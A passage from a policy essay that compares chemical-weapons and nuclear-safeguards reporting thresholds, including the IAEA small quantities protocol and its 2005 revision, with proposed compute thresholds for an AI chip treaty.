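| Other organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
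| All other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 declaration quantities come from the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and those for unscheduled chemicals come from FAS's copy of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The inspection quantities for Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals come from the NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

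For Schedule 2 chemicals, the declaration quantity is one-tenth of the inspection quantity, according to the UK government's guidance for British firms, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). A factory that uses three tonnes of thiodiglycol a year files a form but gets no routine visit. If it used 12 tonnes, the OPCW could inspect it. Inspectors thus learn about sites that might grow into a concern without having to visit all of them. A factory can't avoid declaring by pausing for a year, because the rule covers the previous three calendar years and the next one.

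Two provisions cover sites that fall below the reporting weights. One member can demand a challenge inspection of any location on another's territory. And according to the NACWC, members must declare any site that has made Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals for weapons since 1 January 1946, even if it made only a few grams.

### Laboratories, factories and their complaints

The convention does not require laboratories to declare themselves or accept inspection if they make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. With their government's approval, facilities can make up to 10 kilograms a year for these purposes, according to the treaty text on the NACWC's site.

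National rules also cover quantities below the treaty's thresholds. Australian laboratories below 100 grams still report to the national authorities, whose inspectors may visit, according to ASNO, the Australian safeguards office. In Britain, nobody may possess any Schedule 1 chemical without a government licence, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, the University of Cambridge's guidance for its researchers. The university must also declare each year what it did with Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. Laboratories below 100 grams therefore avoid international inspections, but their governments still know about them.

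Most declared sites are in the lowest-risk group. In testimony from the late 1990s, the U.S. Department of Commerce expected about 2,000 American plant sites to file declarations, more than 90% of them for unscheduled organic chemicals. A chart from India's NACWC lists one site for Schedule 1, 41 for Schedule 2, 39 for Schedule 3 and 574 (88%) for other chemicals. A later version lists 602 sites for other chemicals, up from 360 in the chart's first year. The three scheduled groups together grew more slowly, from 55 sites to 78.

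These plants make nothing that the treaty restricts. According to the US rule in the Federal Register (1999), governments declare the plants to identify facilities that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. Only some of the declared plants receive routine inspections.

Earlier arms treaties had rarely affected private industry, according to the foreword of the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress. Bowman's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), a later briefing for Congress, lists the impact on industry and the loss of trade secrets among the issues in ratification. Inspectors can learn how a factory makes its products by walking through it, and a smaller declaration quantity exposes more factories to that risk.

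At a hearing in April 1997, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the chairman called the treaty "dangerously flawed" and introduced company executives to discuss its "destructive effects" on American business. The Commerce Department, however, had tested its forms with industry, including the Chemical Manufacturers Association, and reported consistently positive reactions. Neither account of the burden is neutral, because the chairman opposed the treaty and the department worked for an administration that wanted it.

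American officials adjusted their rules with small firms in mind, choosing the least burdensome option that complied with the treaty wherever possible, according to an analysis on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. They had little freedom over the quantities, which the treaty had already fixed. A chip treaty would leave national officials in the same position, so universities and businesses would need to make their case before the negotiators agreed on a threshold.

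### A quantity derived from one bomb

Nuclear safeguards start from a different number, the significant quantity, which the IAEA's 2022 glossary defines as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The glossary also estimates how long a prepared state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb.

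| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3 to 12 months |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235.

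A 1967 United Nations report estimated that a single bomb requires 8 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium or 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, including manufacturing losses. According to an IAEA booklet from the early 1980s, the agency kept these weights but also applied them to less pure material. This is cautious, because a bomb needs more material if it is less pure.

According to the booklet, such figures "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and depend partly on policy. An IAEA advisory group proposed these figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. They are still in the 2022 glossary.

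Cost is one reason the IAEA's significant quantities have lasted. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded, which makes any change to the figure politically charged.

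A state under a comprehensive safeguards agreement must place all nuclear material in peaceful use under safeguards once it is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. The eight-kilogram significant quantity is therefore not a reporting threshold. Inspectors use it to decide how large a loss they need to be able to notice, and they use the time needed to make metal parts to decide how often to look.

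Measurement uncertainty limits even that goal. In the early 1980s, measurements at plants that handled powders and liquids were uncertain by about 1%. At a plant that processed 800 kilograms of plutonium a year, that uncertainty alone would have equalled one significant quantity. At a few low-enriched uranium plants, the IAEA accepted a goal of up to five significant quantities. It argued that a state that diverted the uranium would still have to enrich it or put it through a reactor, which would give inspectors another chance to detect the diversion.

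### Small holdings and the 2005 correction

A state can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of nuclear material. The agency's model agreement allows up to one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes of natural uranium, among other limits. These are totals for the whole country, so a government can't enlarge the exemption by dividing its stock among many buildings. The plutonium limit is an eighth of a significant quantity, but the natural uranium limit is roughly a full significant quantity.

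Material can also be exempted for particular uses, such as gram quantities in instrument sensors. Exempt material loses its exemption if the state stores or processes it together with material under safeguards. States that have accepted the additional protocol, a later agreement giving the IAEA more information and access, must report where most of their exempt material is and what they use it for.

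The small quantities protocol went much further than these exemptions by suspending most safeguards procedures. From the 1970s, the IAEA offered it to countries that held less nuclear material than the exemption limits and had none in a nuclear facility. A state with the original protocol reported its imports and exports of nuclear material once a year, but did not have to give the IAEA a list of what it already held or let inspectors in.

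The IAEA could therefore hardly check whether a state qualified for the protocol, because a state that qualified by holding very little didn't have to show how much it held. In early 2005 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called the protocol "a remaining weakness in the safeguards system", as the Arms Control Association reported.

Saudi Arabia signed its own protocol in June, three days after the IAEA's Board of Governors began a meeting at which it discussed the problem. The IAEA was then investigating whether several countries, including Saudi Arabia, had been customers of the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear official Abdul Qadeer Khan. The suspicion was unproven, but the protocol would have left inspectors with few ways to find out whether it was true.

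According to an IAEA paper from that year, the Board could either end the protocol and ask states to give it up, or rewrite the text. It chose to rewrite the text in September 2005, when 76 states had the protocol in force, according to the IAEA's announcement. The new version made three changes, recorded in IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006). States must list all their nuclear material at the start and allow inspections. The protocol is also unavailable to a state that has a nuclear facility or plans to build one, so the waiver ends when a state decides to build, rather than when material arrives.

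The Board could refuse to approve any more of the old texts, but it had to ask states that already had one to amend it. By June 2020, 63 states were using the revised text and 31 still had the old one, according to Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, 核物質管理センター (2022). Almost 15 years after the IAEA recognised the weakness, a third of the protocols still contained it. Three states had switched in the latest reporting period of about a year, and at that rate the other 31 would need another decade.

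### Applying the methods to chips

A chip treaty could copy the tenfold gap between the declaration and inspection thresholds. If it used MIRI's threshold for declarations, owners would report clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and routine inspections would start at 160. But a cluster just below 160 would reach MIRI's proposed ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 73 days, which is too fast to exempt it from routine inspections. The drafters could instead start inspections at the cluster size that would take two years to reach the ban threshold, and set the declaration threshold at a tenth of that size.

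| Ban on training above | Inspections start at | Declarations start at |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | 1.6 H100s |
| 10^25 FLOP | 160 H100s | 16 H100s |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,600 H100s | 160 H100s |

With a ban at 10^24, the declaration line would cover a single eight-chip server and even a workstation with four high-end gaming cards. The two-tier system would be more useful with a ban at 10^25. The hospital with one server of 18 H100-equivalents and the Ohio Supercomputer Center with its 128 H100s would each file a form, and Stanford's 248 would be open to routine inspection.

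Separating the two duties would make a low threshold much less burdensome. On the Pareto curve used earlier to estimate the number of clusters, 87% to 98% of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents have fewer than 1,000. About the same share of chemical sites are in the lowest-risk group. The convention manages that many sites by requiring little of most of their owners, and a compute treaty could likewise give owners of small clusters lighter duties.

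A treaty could also sort chips by type, as the schedules do with chemicals. Counting in H100-equivalents treats 38 gaming cards the same as 16 H100s, although gaming cards have less memory each and slower links between them. Drafters could set the declaration line at 16 for data-centre accelerators and at, say, 200 for gaming cards, which would exempt the animation studio and the university graphics lab. They would need to update the list as gaming cards improved, and a violator might buy whichever type had the looser limit.

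The convention's 100-gram laboratory limit applies to finished poisons with almost no civilian use, so it is a poor precedent for a very low chip threshold. Most chip clusters are closer to ordinary organic chemical plants, which are harmless in themselves but could be turned to a banned purpose. The convention sets its highest reporting quantities for those plants.

MIRI derived its 16-chip threshold in roughly the way the IAEA derived its 8-kilogram figure. Both began with the harm they wanted to prevent, estimated what somebody would need to cause it, and allowed a margin. The nuclear estimate had better evidence behind it. Governments had built and tested nuclear weapons long before 1967, so the UN report could give a fairly good estimate of the material needed for one bomb. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and MIRI describes its 10^24 limit as a gamble. The drafters of a chip treaty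 can still use this method, as long as they publish their assumptions so that others can redo the calculation.

The small quantities protocol is the most direct warning for drafters of a compute treaty. MIRI's draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents without requiring any record from their owners, so inspectors would have no list of exempt sites to check. Drafters who preferred a higher threshold, such as 1,000 chips, could ask owners below it to declare their chips once, keep the right to visit, and end the exemption when an owner orders enough chips to exceed the threshold. They could also give every exemption an expiry date, so that a government would have to agree to the new terms to keep its exemption. The 31 states with the old protocol could keep its terms by doing nothing.

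### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that chips in different places can work together by exchanging data. In Rahman's simulation, two sites, each within the 16-chip line, were enough to exceed MIRI's ban. By contrast, if eight nuclear plants each secretly diverted one kilogram of plutonium, someone would still have to bring it all to one workshop to shape it, and inspectors or police could discover the scheme on any of those journeys.

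The IAEA considered a nuclear version of dispersal that its booklet calls partitioning, in which a state takes less than one significant quantity from each of many facilities. The agency judged it unattractive because the state would have to combine different types of material and rely on the staff of many installations. It added that an inspection system able to prevent partitioning would be politically unacceptable. A compute treaty can't dismiss dispersal as easily, because one H100 works much like another, although technicians at every hidden site could still reveal it.

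The IAEA's rule of counting small holdings across the whole country would stop a state from dispersing exempt chips, but the limit would be unworkably low. If a country's exempt chips could all train one model without losses, and the run had to take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the national allowance would be 16 H100s. With a ban at 10^26 FLOP, the allowance would be 1,600, and the 1,136 chips at Stanford, the Ohio centre and Texas A&M would use more than two-thirds of it. A drafter could allow more because slow connections waste some of the compute, but how much more would depend on how quickly distributed training improved.

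Plutonium also doesn't become more potent over time, and the significant quantity of 8 kilograms, a reasonable estimate in 1977, is still in use. But the safe number of chips shrinks as algorithms improve, which they do about threefold a year. At that rate, 8 kilograms would have fallen below one gram by the mid-1980s. The chemical quantities have been equally stable, and the British guidance of 2025 repeats the Schedule 2 weights in the treaty. Neither system is evidence that governments could agree to lower a threshold every year, and the dispute over 4 or 8 kilograms of plutonium suggests that paying for the extra inspections would be difficult.

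Chips also have far more owners. In 1982, the IAEA carried out almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities, or 3.4 per facility. By the same Pareto estimate, inspecting every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents that often would take between 2,700 and 21,000 inspections a year for every 100 clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents. The chemical convention is a better model for such numbers, but a factory making 200 tonnes of a chemical every year is harder to move than a few servers, which fit in a van and can be resold within a day.

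The nuclear system doesn't show how the United States and China could inspect each other. Both are among the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT does not require to accept safeguards. Under voluntary agreements, they list civilian facilities and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes no such exception, so American and Chinese factories have the same reporting thresholds as Indian ones.
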